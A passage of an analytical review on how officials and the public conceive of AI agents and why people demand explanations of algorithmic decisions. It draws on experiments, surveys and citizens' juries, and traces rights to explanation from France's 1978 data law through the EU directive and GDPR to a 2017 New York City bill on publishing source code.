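An AI agent is usually a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a database search, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. This repeats until the task is finished. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven descriptions of such systems with the technical documentation of six developers. Most come from regulators, governments and international bodies, but one is a bank's press release and another is an academic working paper. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

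| What the document says | Who wrote it | What happens, according to Osmond and Jego |
|---|---|---|
| Agents make "judgment calls" and weigh tradeoffs | European Commission | The model predicts tokens from its instructions and input |
| An agent "adapts continuously through learning" and has a memory | Government of New South Wales | The weights stay fixed; software stores text and puts it back into the context |
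| An agent designs its own workflow | New Zealand's business ministry | The model writes text, and other software turns it into commands |
| The system has "full control" | Singapore's data protection commission | Nobody has to confirm an action before the software carries it out |
| Agents might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data" | European Data Protection Supervisor, a privacy watchdog | An agent can reach only the data and tools the developer gave it |

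Osmond and Jego blame the way officials produce these documents. Lawyers, civil servants and diplomats draft them without engineers, and the only words they have for what a system does are the ones they use for people. They also inherit concepts from a time when an AI system took an input and returned a single prediction. No binding legal definition of an agent exists, so drafters use informal ones.

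Parts of this are convincing, but Osmond and Jego give no evidence about who took part in the drafting. They infer the absence of engineers from the wording, which is weak evidence because engineers use the same wording. The Commission's report says that agents can "set goals, plan, and execute tasks", and the same words appear in Google Cloud's documentation, which Osmond and Jego use as a standard of accuracy. Their own proposed definition describes agents as "perceiving context" and "planning". An official who writes that an agent plans may therefore know at least as much about the technology as Google's writers do.

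### Harmless shorthand or a wrong rule

One way to test whether a word does damage in a rule is to replace it with a description of the mechanism and see whether the rule still makes sense. "Full control" easily passes this test because the Singapore document explains that no human oversees the execution of decisions, which is the fact a regulator needs. "Decides" also passes, because a refusal has the same effect on the applicant whether or not the software deliberated.

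The regulator's warning about new uses for personal data is also reasonable, even if the verb "determine" makes the software sound too human. Osmond and Jego treat the warning as their clearest example of imagining the software as a person, and argue that the developer's instructions and access controls strictly limit what an agent does. Access controls do limit it, but instructions are only text that the model usually follows. Osmond and Jego make this point themselves when they criticize the academic working paper's proposal that an agent check its own plans against a treaty. They also say that developers can't foresee the steps an agent will take. An agent with legitimate access to customer records could therefore use them for something nobody intended.

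The word "learns" can make a system seem harder to explain than it is. Suppose a shop's agent refused a customer a refund in June, having granted her one in identical circumstances in March. If the agent's weights are fixed, and the shop changed neither the model nor its instructions, the most likely cause is a stored note that the software placed in the context in June but not in March. Someone at the shop could find that note, show it to the customer and delete it. An official who believes that the agent has learned from experience may instead conclude that the reason lies in its changed weights, where nobody can read it. Osmond and Jego also worry that a law might require companies to re-certify agents because they "learn", while ignoring the text that the companies store and retrieve. Testing an agent again from time to time may still be sensible, because new notes can change its behaviour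 a great deal.

The word "reasons" could mislead in the other direction. A regulator who takes it literally might assume that an agent's chain of thought faithfully records why the agent acted.

Osmond and Jego don't point to any case where a word for thinking has led to a bad rule in practice. Some of the plainest mistakes they identify don't involve such words. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Commission both reserve the term "agentic AI" for several agents working together. A rule with that scope would not cover a single agent that can change a customer database.

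Their objection to "levels of autonomy" is less persuasive. They consider the phrase a misunderstanding because the loop is either there or not, but a company can let an agent search freely and still require a person to approve every payment, which is surely a level of autonomy. Technical knowledge doesn't always prevent errors either. Osmond and Jego write that a language model predicts tokens "to minimise a loss function", which is true of training but not of the finished model that answers a customer.

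### Readable systems that pass for black boxes

Much of the public believes that programmers wrote the rules inside systems that are in fact trained. Scholars of government sometimes make the opposite mistake and discuss written rules as if nobody could read them. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, divide the AI that governments use into five types:

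- hand-coded systems, which follow rules that people wrote
- glass-box systems, which learn their rules from data but remain readable to experts, like the credit scorecard
- black-box systems, which learn rules that even experts can't follow
- general-purpose systems such as language models
- agentic systems

They then read 91 widely cited papers on AI in government, published between 2019 and 2025. They couldn't tell which type of system 50 of the papers (55%) were about. They found that 31% justified their topic with one type of system but studied another, in a way that affected the argument, and 41% drew conclusions that went beyond the type they had studied. One of their examples is a 2019 article by Wirtz and co-authors that presents opacity as a challenge of AI in general, although its table of applications includes rule-based systems.

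They suspect the habit has historical causes. Much of the basic literature appeared between 2019 and 2022, when trained risk scores were the most advanced AI that governments used. A trained risk score probably caused the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which drew many researchers to the subject.

The researchers flagged a paper for a single mismatch, which pushes the percentages up. A second reader could remove flags but not add any, which pushes them down, so Rystrøm and colleagues call their figures conservative. More importantly, the percentages describe scholars' writing rather than officials' beliefs. Officials may have studied under these scholars or read their work, but nobody has measured how much they absorbed.

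If officials do share the habit, people could lose explanations that would be easy to give. Florida, Texas and California have used hand-coded software to determine who is eligible for public benefits. According to the legal scholarship that Rystrøm and colleagues cite, such systems typically failed because programmers had coded a rule wrongly or distorted the policy behind it. If such a system refuses a claimant, she could in principle see the exact rule it applied and compare it with the law. An official who assumes that all AI is a black box might tell her that this is impossible, or pay for a post-hoc method to approximate rules that the agency could read directly from the code.

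Printing out the rules wouldn't always be enough. Thousands of interacting rules can be too many for anyone to follow, and even a simple rule can have effects that aren't clear from its wording. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that denies benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months. It mentions neither sex nor children, but it could exclude women who had been on maternity leave.

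People also use "black box" for software that is merely secret. Jacobson and colleagues report that in 2019 the sponsor of an Idaho bill on risk scores for defendants awaiting trial said "we need to see inside the black box". The law that followed opened the documents behind such risk-scoring tools to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. This disclosure is very useful if the documents contain a short formula, but much less so if they describe a neural network.

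## Why people want explanations from machines

The sponsor of the Idaho bill wanted to see inside software that scores defendants. Judges assess the same risk, and their thinking is also hard to inspect. Experiments show that people ask more of the software than of the judge, and part of the reason seems to be a mistaken belief about human beings rather than AI. Still, people ask for much of the same explanation from one another.

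### Judges, recruiters and radiologists

In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi and colleagues ran three online experiments with about 200 people each. Participants were assigned at random to read about a decision made by either a human or an algorithm. In the first experiment, a judge or an algorithm rated a car thief as likely to reoffend, and he went to prison for five years. In the second, a recruiter or an algorithm screened job candidates using recorded video interviews. In the third, a radiologist or an algorithm made diagnoses from medical scans.

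Participants then rated three statements from 1 to 7. Two said the decision-maker should have to explain exactly what information it considered and exactly how it weighted that information. The third said it was all right for the decision-maker not to explain exactly how it reached the result, so the researchers reversed its scores. The table gives the average demand for transparency.

| Decision | Demand on the human | Demand on the algorithm | Gap in standard deviations |
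|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 5.17 | 5.79 | 0.59 |
| Job screening | 4.73 | 5.66 | 0.73 |
| Medical diagnosis | 5.43 | 5.77 | 0.36 |

People demanded more explanation from the algorithm than from the human in all three cases, with effect sizes from small to fairly large. But they also demanded a good deal from the humans, and even the recruiter scored well above the scale's midpoint of 4. If these participants had held the diagnostic algorithm to the standard they set for the radiologist, they would still have wanted it to explain itself, so whatever causes the gap can't account for the whole demand.

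The wording may also have widened the gap. Many algorithms give each input an exact weight, so it makes sense to ask for it. A recruiter probably has no exact weights to report, so a participant who demanded less of her may have been realistic about people rather than lenient. The participants also didn't learn what sort of algorithm it was, and some presumably pictured a list of rules, which would be easy to explain fully.

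### The feeling of understanding a person

Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people ask humans for less explanation than machines because they believe they already understand other people. To test this, they used the illusion of explanatory depth, a mistaken belief that one understands a process, which weakens when one tries to explain it step by step. For example, many people feel they know how a zip works until they try to describe it.

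In one experiment, 400 people rated how well they understood how either a radiologist or an algorithm examines scans for osteoarthritis. They then wrote out the process in detail, putting "GAP" wherever they couldn't explain something, and rated their understanding again. At first, those asked about the radiologist claimed to understand more than those asked about the algorithm (4.17 against 3.23 out of 7). After the writing task, the ratings fell to 3.11 and 2.72, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The participants had known little about either process, and they had overrated their understanding of the algorithm too, though by less.

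The extra confidence about humans seems to come from projection, in which people imagine how they would decide and assume that another person does much the same. Half of the participants in the osteoarthritis experiment first wrote about how they fundamentally differ from a radiologist or an algorithm. Among them, the initial rating for the radiologist was only 3.25, close to the algorithm's 3.51. The exercise hardly changed the rating for the algorithm, presumably because few people had imagined themselves in its place.

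Bonezzi and colleagues found the same thing in another way with 400 people and a decision about parole. They told half of them that ordinary people are good at judging whether an offender will reoffend, and the other half that ordinary people are very bad at it. The first group thought they understood a judge better than an algorithm (4.64 against 3.96), but the second group did not (3.76 against 3.99). The statements changed how well people thought they understood a judge, although neither contained any information about how judges work.

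This error differs from the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers. The participants' modest ratings of how well they understood the algorithm were more accurate than their ratings of how well they understood the humans. If they discovered that they had overestimated their understanding of the humans, they might demand less explanation from algorithms or, just as plausibly, more from judges.

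A further experiment measured trust instead. After imagining that they had failed a video screening, participants trusted a recruiter's decision more than an algorithm's, by 1.18 points on a 7-point scale. In a statistical model of the results, the feeling of understanding accounted for 0.44 points of that gap, leaving more than 60% to other causes. The researchers also measured understanding and trust at the same time, so the model relies on a correlation between them.

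Medical patients show a similar pattern. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, report five experiments with 2,699 people. Participants overestimated how well they understood human doctors' decisions, and believed they understood them better than algorithms' decisions. This made them more reluctant to use an algorithm. Brief explanations that gave people a stronger sense of understanding the algorithm made them more willing to use it. The results of a field study with Google advertisements for a skin cancer app (14,013 observations) were consistent with these findings.

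These results are useful to anyone who wants patients to accept medical AI, but they don't show that wanting an explanation is a mistake. A patient who becomes more willing to use an app after hearing how it works has received something she wanted. Cadario and colleagues increased people's sense of understanding, which can grow without any real understanding, and measured willingness to use the algorithm rather than demand for explanation.

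### The dispute over a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) had already worried, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, that automated decisions are held to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. They reviewed evidence that much human decision-making has transparency problems too, and argued that AI is not much worse in some respects and is better in others. The experiments on judges and radiologists support their suggested explanation for the high standard.

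In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces their case to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill attacks the second premise, which does look like the weaker one. If a judge and a risk score are equally opaque, one could conclude that both should be more transparent. Many participants in the sentencing experiment apparently thought so, since they also wanted a great deal of explanation from the judge.

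Bonezzi and colleagues agree with Zerilli and colleagues on policy, warning that holding algorithms to stricter standards of transparency than less accurate humans may be impractical and even harmful to society. Emma Young, who covered the work for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, points out that this argument depends heavily on the algorithms being more accurate. She thinks clear evidence of that in hiring, healthcare and punishment would do more to win over a sceptical public. The descriptions that participants read in the three experiments on transparency didn't mention accuracy, so participants had a sensible reason to ask how the algorithms worked.

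In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue for a double standard in which some kinds of situation call for more transparency from an algorithm than from a person. One point in their favour is that explaining a decision can change how a person makes later ones. A loan officer who tells an applicant that short employment was the problem will feel some pressure to treat the next such applicant the same way, whereas a post-hoc explanation of a neural network's decision does not affect how the network decides the next case.

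Machines can also make mistakes that no person would make. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. When a human driver brakes for no reason, people can guess from experience that the driver was tired or distracted. Such guesses are less reliable with software, so people need an explanation more. This argument relies on a correct understanding of trained models, and would be weaker if a programmer had written all the rules.

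Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, offers a way to avoid the dispute. A hiring committee can explain a rejection by saying that the references were unconvincing or that the candidate lacked relevant experience, without describing what happened in its members' brains. Vaassen thinks an adequate standard for AI would also require only limited access to its workings. That access matters for autonomy, a person's ability to shape her own life, because someone who doesn't know what a decision depended on can't plan around it. A committee that gives no reasons harms her in this way as much as software that gives no explanation, so the argument applies the same standard to both.

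A machine's equivalent of "the references were unconvincing" is harder to identify. That sentence reports what someone thought, and Vaassen notes that many people deny that current algorithms have anything like thoughts. The lender's statement that two more years in a job would have changed the outcome may be a usable substitute, because it helps the applicant plan without attributing thoughts to the software.

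Some evidence suggests that ordinary people reason as Vaassen does. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions. The aspects of justice that matter to people in human decisions seemed to matter in much the same way in algorithmic ones. People may therefore apply to machines an expectation they formed long before, when dealing with employers, officials and banks.

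### What people would give up for an explanation

People can say they want explanations without giving anything up, so several researchers have asked them to weigh explanations against something else, usually accuracy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents, conducted with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. Of the respondents, 62% thought that an explanation should always accompany a decision, while only 8% thought accuracy was more important than an explanation.

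The 62% includes 37% of all respondents who wanted humans, not computers, to make the decisions. About a quarter of respondents would accept a computer's decision as long as it always came with an explanation. The larger group wanted explanations as part of wanting a person in charge, so better explanations from software would not satisfy them. Having humans make the decisions was the most popular answer among people aged 55 and over. Those aged 18 to 34 most often said that an explanation should sometimes be given even if it reduces accuracy.

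Before answering, respondents read that many AI systems aim to be faster and more accurate than humans, but that it may not always be possible to explain their decisions. This wording presupposed a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, although researchers dispute whether models that people can understand must be less accurate. Respondents also weren't told how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation or what the decision was about. Only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether people will repay a loan, and 18% of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, so many were probably judging an idea rather than something they had encountered.

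A citizens' jury is better suited to such a question because its members have time to learn. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two of them, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the evidence. They considered four uses of AI and, for each, voted for one of three systems:

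- an expert system, which was less accurate than a human expert but could explain every step
- a random forest, which combines many decision trees, was as accurate as an expert and could show which factors mattered but not how
- a deep learning system (a large neural network), which was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation

| Case | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
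|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The system that gave no explanation received 86% and 92% of the votes in the medical cases, but only 25% in recruitment and 22% in criminal justice. The recruitment figure combines votes from juries that disagreed. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the system with a partial explanation, while the Manchester jurors divided their votes equally among the three systems.

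In the kidney case, jurors felt a patient mainly needs to know that there is a match. One compared it to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In the stroke case, they noted that doctors don't usually explain how they reached a diagnosis. For recruitment, many thought no single person was best for a job, so extra accuracy mattered little, whereas feedback could help a rejected candidate do better next time. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation might help an offender change and give him something to discuss with the authorities. Jurors also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in medicine, and thought explanations would help people find and challenge the bias. Some, though, hoped AI would correct the biases of human decision-makers.

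Almost all these reasons concern what someone can do with an explanation, and none depends on believing that a programmer wrote the rules or that the system looked up an answer. The jurors had also just had five days of teaching, so their votes in the recruitment and criminal justice cases are the best available evidence that people can understand the technology reasonably well and still want explanations. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had recorded the jurors' preferences beforehand, because the teaching might have weakened an existing demand or created a new one.

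Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their comparison between medicine and the other fields. A patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity spoke about the medical cases, but the witnesses in the other cases were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters, rather than people the systems would judge. Hearing from a rejected job candidate might have made the jurors even keener on explanations. The researchers also concede that they assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which doesn't exist where a simple model performs as well as a complex one.

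*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) found a milder version of the same pattern. The study asked 468 people, mostly from the UK, to choose a system on behalf of an organization. The options were 75% accuracy with full transparency, 85% with partial transparency and 95% with none. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. But the field, the wording and the participants' accountability together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices, and differences between individual people were far larger than differences between fields.

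### High stakes raise both demands

High stakes don't seem to account for these differences, because the jurors wanted less explanation for a kidney transplant than for a job application, even though the transplant has higher stakes. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) help make sense of this in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. In seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK, they asked about explanations that reduced accuracy and explanations that did not.

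When they didn't have to give anything up for an explanation, people wanted one, especially when the stakes were high. They rated 20 uses of AI by how important it was that the AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately". They put reviewing parole at the top of the scale and organizing photos near the bottom. In a later study, the researchers varied the circumstances of the same decision. People cared more about an explanation when more depended on the outcome and when the thing at stake, such as a vaccine, was scarce. It made no clear difference whether the AI decided by itself or only advised a human.

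When more explanation meant less accuracy, people tended to prefer accuracy, and this preference was stronger when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. High stakes therefore make people want both explanation and accuracy more, but the desire for accuracy increases slightly more. In the largest of these studies, with 1,344 people, the stakes had an extremely small effect on the choice.

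The framing of the choice probably favoured accuracy. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". A system that is never right is of little use, even if it is completely explainable. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

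These findings seem to contradict the Ada Lovelace survey, and Parker (2025), in *License to build*, reports only the survey's result. Summarizing the Ada Lovelace Institute's research on AI in public services, she writes that people value human explainability above increased accuracy when they have to choose. That is true of the question the institute asked, but when a question makes clear what the extra accuracy would achieve, such as a better match for a donated kidney, people can easily prefer accuracy. People probably don't have a general preference for explanations over accuracy, because their choice depends on the particular decision.

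### Does knowing more reduce the demand?

If people wanted explanations because they misunderstood AI, those who understood it better should want them less. Many researchers seem to expect something similar of public attitudes in general. In Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, referring to a University College London survey, says that AI researchers have a "deficit model" of the public, attributing a lack of trust in AI to a lack of knowledge. She says the public has nuanced views on how AI might affect society, and that these views don't depend on technical knowledge.

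In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from many countries, conducted in the summer of 2024. They write that scientists and policymakers have often blamed mistrust of other technologies on ignorance, and that social research has shown this explanation to be flawed. About 5% of the researchers said their greatest worry about AI was the public's poor understanding of it, and about 4% said it was the black box problem.

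One survey result appears to support the deficit model. The researchers were on average less concerned about the need for explanation than the British public was in an earlier Ada Lovelace and Turing survey. Perhaps they had learned that explanations matter less than people think, but they also differ from the public in other ways. Among the researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57% of the UK public. They may also find it easier to imagine building an AI system than being refused a loan by one. Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely.

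Comparisons among non-experts avoid some of these problems. Hunsicker and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's knowledge of AI and their choice between accuracy and transparency. People who enjoyed exploring technology chose transparency more often, the opposite of what the deficit model would suggest. Nussberger and colleagues found that the effects of stakes and scarcity remained after controlling for knowledge of computer science.

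Two recent healthcare studies fit this picture, though neither is strong evidence. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (2026) found no relationship between people's AI literacy and how risky they thought automated decisions were, but suggests that its measure of literacy may have been too crude. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a workshop at a European university hospital where 13 of 29 respondents had never come across the idea of AI transparency. Even so, 25 of the 29 rated it important or very important, though it is easy to say so when asked. They required more transparency as the AI moved from informing patients towards choosing their treatment.

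Together, these studies make it unlikely that the demand for explanation comes simply from ignorance. But none of them reports whether people held the particular misconceptions that matter here. Hunsicker and colleagues, for example, asked participants how much they knew about AI but did not test whether they thought that a model looks up its answers. Someone can know a lot about AI products and still believe this, as 44% of regular chatbot users did in the American survey. So the researchers may have found no effect of knowledge partly because they measured it poorly.

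### Appeals and someone to hold responsible

Looking at what else people want is a more direct way to learn why they want explanations. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI and let them choose several answers. They chose laws and regulations most often (72%), followed by procedures for appealing against AI decisions (65%) and information on how an AI system made a decision about them (61%). The published figures don't show how many people chose both appeals and information, but the two are connected, because an applicant who wants to appeal against a refusal needs to know what to dispute.

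For AI that estimates the risk of cancer from a scan, 50% of respondents were also concerned about accountability for mistakes and 41% about transparency. In the research that Parker summarizes, people distrusted those in power and the motives of the private companies that supply AI to public services. One participant thought that AI was already at work in people's lives "in a slightly underhand way". People who think like this may want an explanation mainly because having to give one makes it harder for an organization to hide what it is doing.

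They have some reason for this suspicion. Nussberger and colleagues mention a case from the Covid-19 pandemic in which a vaccine allocation put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials in charge blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Someone who pictured an algorithm as rules written by a programmer would have been right to ask for those rules, while anyone who believed that all algorithms are unreadable would have had to accept the excuse.

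### Buijsman's case for explainable decisions

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, asks whether people have good reasons to want explanations, which is a separate question from what actually moves them. He starts from the view that they don't, which several philosophers have defended for medicine and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Alex London argues that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked, and that insisting on explainable but less accurate AI can harm patients. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that a reliable process justifies trust in its results even if nobody can see how it reaches them. Maya Krishnan adds that developers can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without explaining the model.

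Buijsman's first reply accepts that outcomes are what matter. He argues that an AI system's accuracy doesn't determine how good the final decisions are, because in high-risk settings a person usually decides what to do with the system's output. In one experiment he cites, people had to identify deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with the help of an AI that was right 86% of the time, largely because they stuck to their own answers when it disagreed. In another, professional recruiters did worse with a more accurate assistant than with a less accurate one, apparently because they stopped making an effort. Good explanations might help people judge when to follow the machine, though he concedes that the usual explanation methods have so far brought little or no improvement.

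Explanations also help to correct mistakes. A rejected loan applicant may agree with every fact the lender used and still object to the reasoning. She might accept that she has been in her job for only eight months but argue that this shouldn't count against someone who left her last job to care for a parent. She couldn't make that argument with only a list of the data and a figure for the system's overall accuracy.

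His other reply is that fair procedures matter as well as good outcomes, an idea known as procedural justice. For example, a court should let a defendant speak even if his testimony won't change the verdict. Kate Vredenburgh derives a right to explanation from people's interest in representing themselves, both in planning how to reach their goals under a set of rules and in holding someone to account afterwards. Seth Lazar argues from democratic legitimacy that those who use AI to exercise power over others owe them an explanation, however good the results are.

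Buijsman thinks that replacing explanations with general information about a system, such as its goals, its error rates and the procedures for objecting, would let people protest against the use of the system as a whole, but not against a mistake in their own case.

Still, he thinks decisions must be explainable, not every model, and an organization can often arrange its work so that a person can explain a decision without referring to the AI. In an example he takes from Zerilli and colleagues, a health insurer's software automatically pays claims that score highly enough, and employees assess the rest without any help from the AI. The insurer can't fully explain why the software approved a claim, but few people will complain about that. Anyone whose claim fails can talk to the employee who rejected it.

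This arrangement is attractive, but the AI still affects how claimants are treated. A claimant whose case goes to an employee waits longer than others, and may face more suspicion, because of a score that nobody can explain. If the software sends claims from one neighbourhood to the employees more often, people there will also receive more refusals, even if each refusal comes with a sensible reason. Buijsman's solution also relies on the employees' accounts of their own reasoning, which Zerilli and colleagues would say can be unreliable. Buijsman answers that an imperfect explanation still gives other people something to examine and dispute. He also accepts that if an opaque system produces better results despite these difficulties, arguments about outcomes don't count against it, leaving only the procedural ones.

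His argument doesn't depend on any of the public's misconceptions. He correctly describes neural networks as systems whose operations are visible but too numerous and too hard to interpret individually. The public may not want explanations for the reasons he gives, although the wish to appeal and the jurors' comments on feedback and bias are close to his reasons.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

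To find out how much of the demand for explanation rests on error, researchers would have to correct the error and see how the demand changes. For the illusion about humans, they could ask some participants to explain step by step how a judge or an algorithm assesses a defendant, and then ask all participants how much that decision-maker should have to explain. If the exercise closed the gap between judge and algorithm because people demanded more of the judge, that would suggest the illusion had been reducing scrutiny of judges. If it closed the gap because people demanded less of the algorithm, Zerilli and colleagues would have a much stronger case that the standard for machines is too high.

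The misconceptions about machines need a separate test. Some participants would learn how training sets a network's weights, and the researchers would check that they no longer believed the model relies on stored answers or handwritten rules. Their demand for explanation might fall once they realized that the weights contain no reason for a particular refusal. It might also rise, if it disturbed them that the developers can't look one up. In a third comparison, the researchers could vary whether the person affected can appeal. If demand changed with the right to appeal but not with the lesson about networks, it would be hard to attribute to a misconception about the technology.

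Nobody appears to have run this experiment, although earlier studies include most of its parts. Bonezzi and colleagues measured the demand for transparency in three experiments and weakened the illusion in others, but never did both with the same participants. Cadario and colleagues measured willingness to use medical AI. The short video on how language models generate text came closest to a lesson about the machine, but its researchers asked about mental capacities and reliance, not explanations.

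Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. A standard power calculation gives four groups of about 90 people, fewer in total than took part in the parole experiment. With that many, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the change if the step-by-step task removed the gap between the judge and the algorithm. If the task only halved the gap, detecting the change would take about four times as many people.

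## How pictures of the machine entered the law

No experiment can show whether legislators would have passed different laws if they had understood AI better, so the evidence has to come from reports, drafts and amendments. These sometimes record what their writers thought a computer does. Often the only evidence is that a rule's wording suits a list of written instructions better than a neural network. That is weak evidence of a misconception, because the drafters may have copied the wording from an older law or chosen it for reasons unrelated to computers.

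### France's right to know the reasoning

Early in 1974, the French press and public reacted sharply to SAFARI, a project to use a single identifier for each person across all public files. The prime minister stopped government departments from linking any more files without his permission, and the government appointed a commission to propose safeguards. The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) reported that it had found few violations of people's freedoms but expected the risks to grow.

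The commission wanted people to be able to dispute the "truths" that come out of computers, so its report said they should be able to know and discuss the data and processes behind any result that an organization used against them. Computer specialists objected that the processes were numerous and kept changing. The commission accepted this but insisted that organizations keep a record of any process with significant effects. It called such processes "the computer translation of logical reasoning" and thought that this reasoning should be archived.

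That was a fair description of ordinary administrative software in 1975. If a program calculated a pension, someone had worked out the steps beforehand, and a pensioner who asked for the reasoning could in principle get it. The commission also knew of harder cases, such as planners' mathematical models of cities and river basins. It warned that the official in charge usually couldn't analyze such a model and could challenge it only with common sense, so it wanted the specialists to disclose their data and all the intellectual steps that had led to the program. This remedy works only if a person took those steps. The developers of a neural network can disclose how they chose the data and the training method, but nobody worked out the steps by which the network turns a loan application into a score.

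Parliament made the idea law. Article 3 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and "reasoning" used in automated processing when the results are used against them. Article 2 bars organizations from judging a person's behaviour solely on an automated profile, and bars courts from basing such judgments on one at all.

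A 2018 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, traces the law to the controversy over linked files and to the commission's work. Article 3 also follows the structure of the commission's sentence about knowing and discussing data and processes, but replaces "discuss" with "contest" and "processes" with "reasoning", a word the commission had itself used to describe those processes. The Sénat, the upper house, rewrote much of the bill in November 1977 but accepted this article unchanged (*Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés*, 1977). The reason for the rule was the fear that the state would link its files and that people would be unable to challenge a computer's decision. A largely correct picture of the computer determined what people would receive under the rule, and it made "the reasoning" look like something every organization would have on file.

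### Reasons for refusing credit

American lawmakers started from the decision rather than the machine. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so. The French commission knew of this law but decided against making automatic notices a general rule, because they would be burdensome and expensive.

Lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The original act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status, and the amendment added race, religion, age and other grounds. The Senate committee responsible gave two arguments for requiring reasons. Lenders who knew they would have to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate, and rejected applicants would learn where their credit fell short. Neither argument depends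 on how a lender reaches its decisions. The British citizens' jurors gave much the same arguments four decades later when they discussed bias and feedback.

Some lenders already used scorecards in the 1970s, and the regulations under the Act took account of them. A lender may not tell an applicant only that her score was too low; it has to name the main reasons. This is easy with a scorecard. The applicant who scored 8 on the three-line card got 5 points for high utilization and 3 for short employment, so those are the reasons. The regulations were therefore written with learned models in mind as well as programmers' rules, but these were models that anyone could read.

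The same duty now applies, without any rewording, to lenders that use neural networks, because it concerns the reasons for a refusal and doesn't mention software. But naming the main reasons has become much harder, since a network has no table of points to read them from. The demand itself can hardly come from a misconception about AI, because Congress imposed it on loan officers too.

### From "reasoning" to "logic involved"

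The EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people the right to know the "logic involved" in automatic processing of data about them, at least for decisions made without human involvement that evaluated things like their creditworthiness or performance at work. The French law had combined a similar right with a similar limit on automated decisions 17 years earlier, which makes it a likely model for the directive. The directive was also meant to harmonize national laws so that data could move freely between member states, which gave its drafters good reason to reuse what those laws already contained. But this is an inference from similar texts, and only the drafting papers could prove it.

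The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept the phrase. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) describe the result as a right to "meaningful" information about the logic involved and the expected consequences of the processing. They note that experts disagree about whether this is a right to an explanation, and that the regulation sets no minimum for the kind or amount of explanation a person should get.

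| Text | What a person may know |
|---|---|
| Commission informatique et libertés, 1975 | The data and processes behind a result used against her |
| French law, 1978 | The information and reasoning used in the processing |
| EU directive, 1995 | The logic involved in the processing |
| GDPR, applied since 2018 | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the expected consequences |

"Logic" is a looser word than "reasoning". It can mean the steps of a program or the general basis of a decision, such as a lender's comparison of applicants with earlier borrowers. Because the second meaning still makes sense for trained models, the word was easier to apply to them, but its ambiguity left unclear which meaning the law requires.

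Inherited wording is a serious alternative to the theory that lawmakers misunderstood AI, since a drafter can reuse an accepted phrase without picturing a machine at all. In France, the inheritance was deliberate. When Parliament was debating new rules on government algorithms for a law it passed in 2016, Tardy proposed in *Amendement n° CL12* to state that the rules didn't replace the existing data-protection right to information about automated decisions. He cited the French data protection authority, which had pointed out that this right already existed. The amendment failed, but it shows that people working on the bill saw the new duty as an addition to an old one.

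### New York's bill to publish source code

On 24 August 2017, James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill about the algorithms that city agencies used to target services, impose penalties or police people. The bill would have required agencies to publish the source code and to let members of the public submit their own data and see the results, according to the official summary quoted by Harihareswara (2017).

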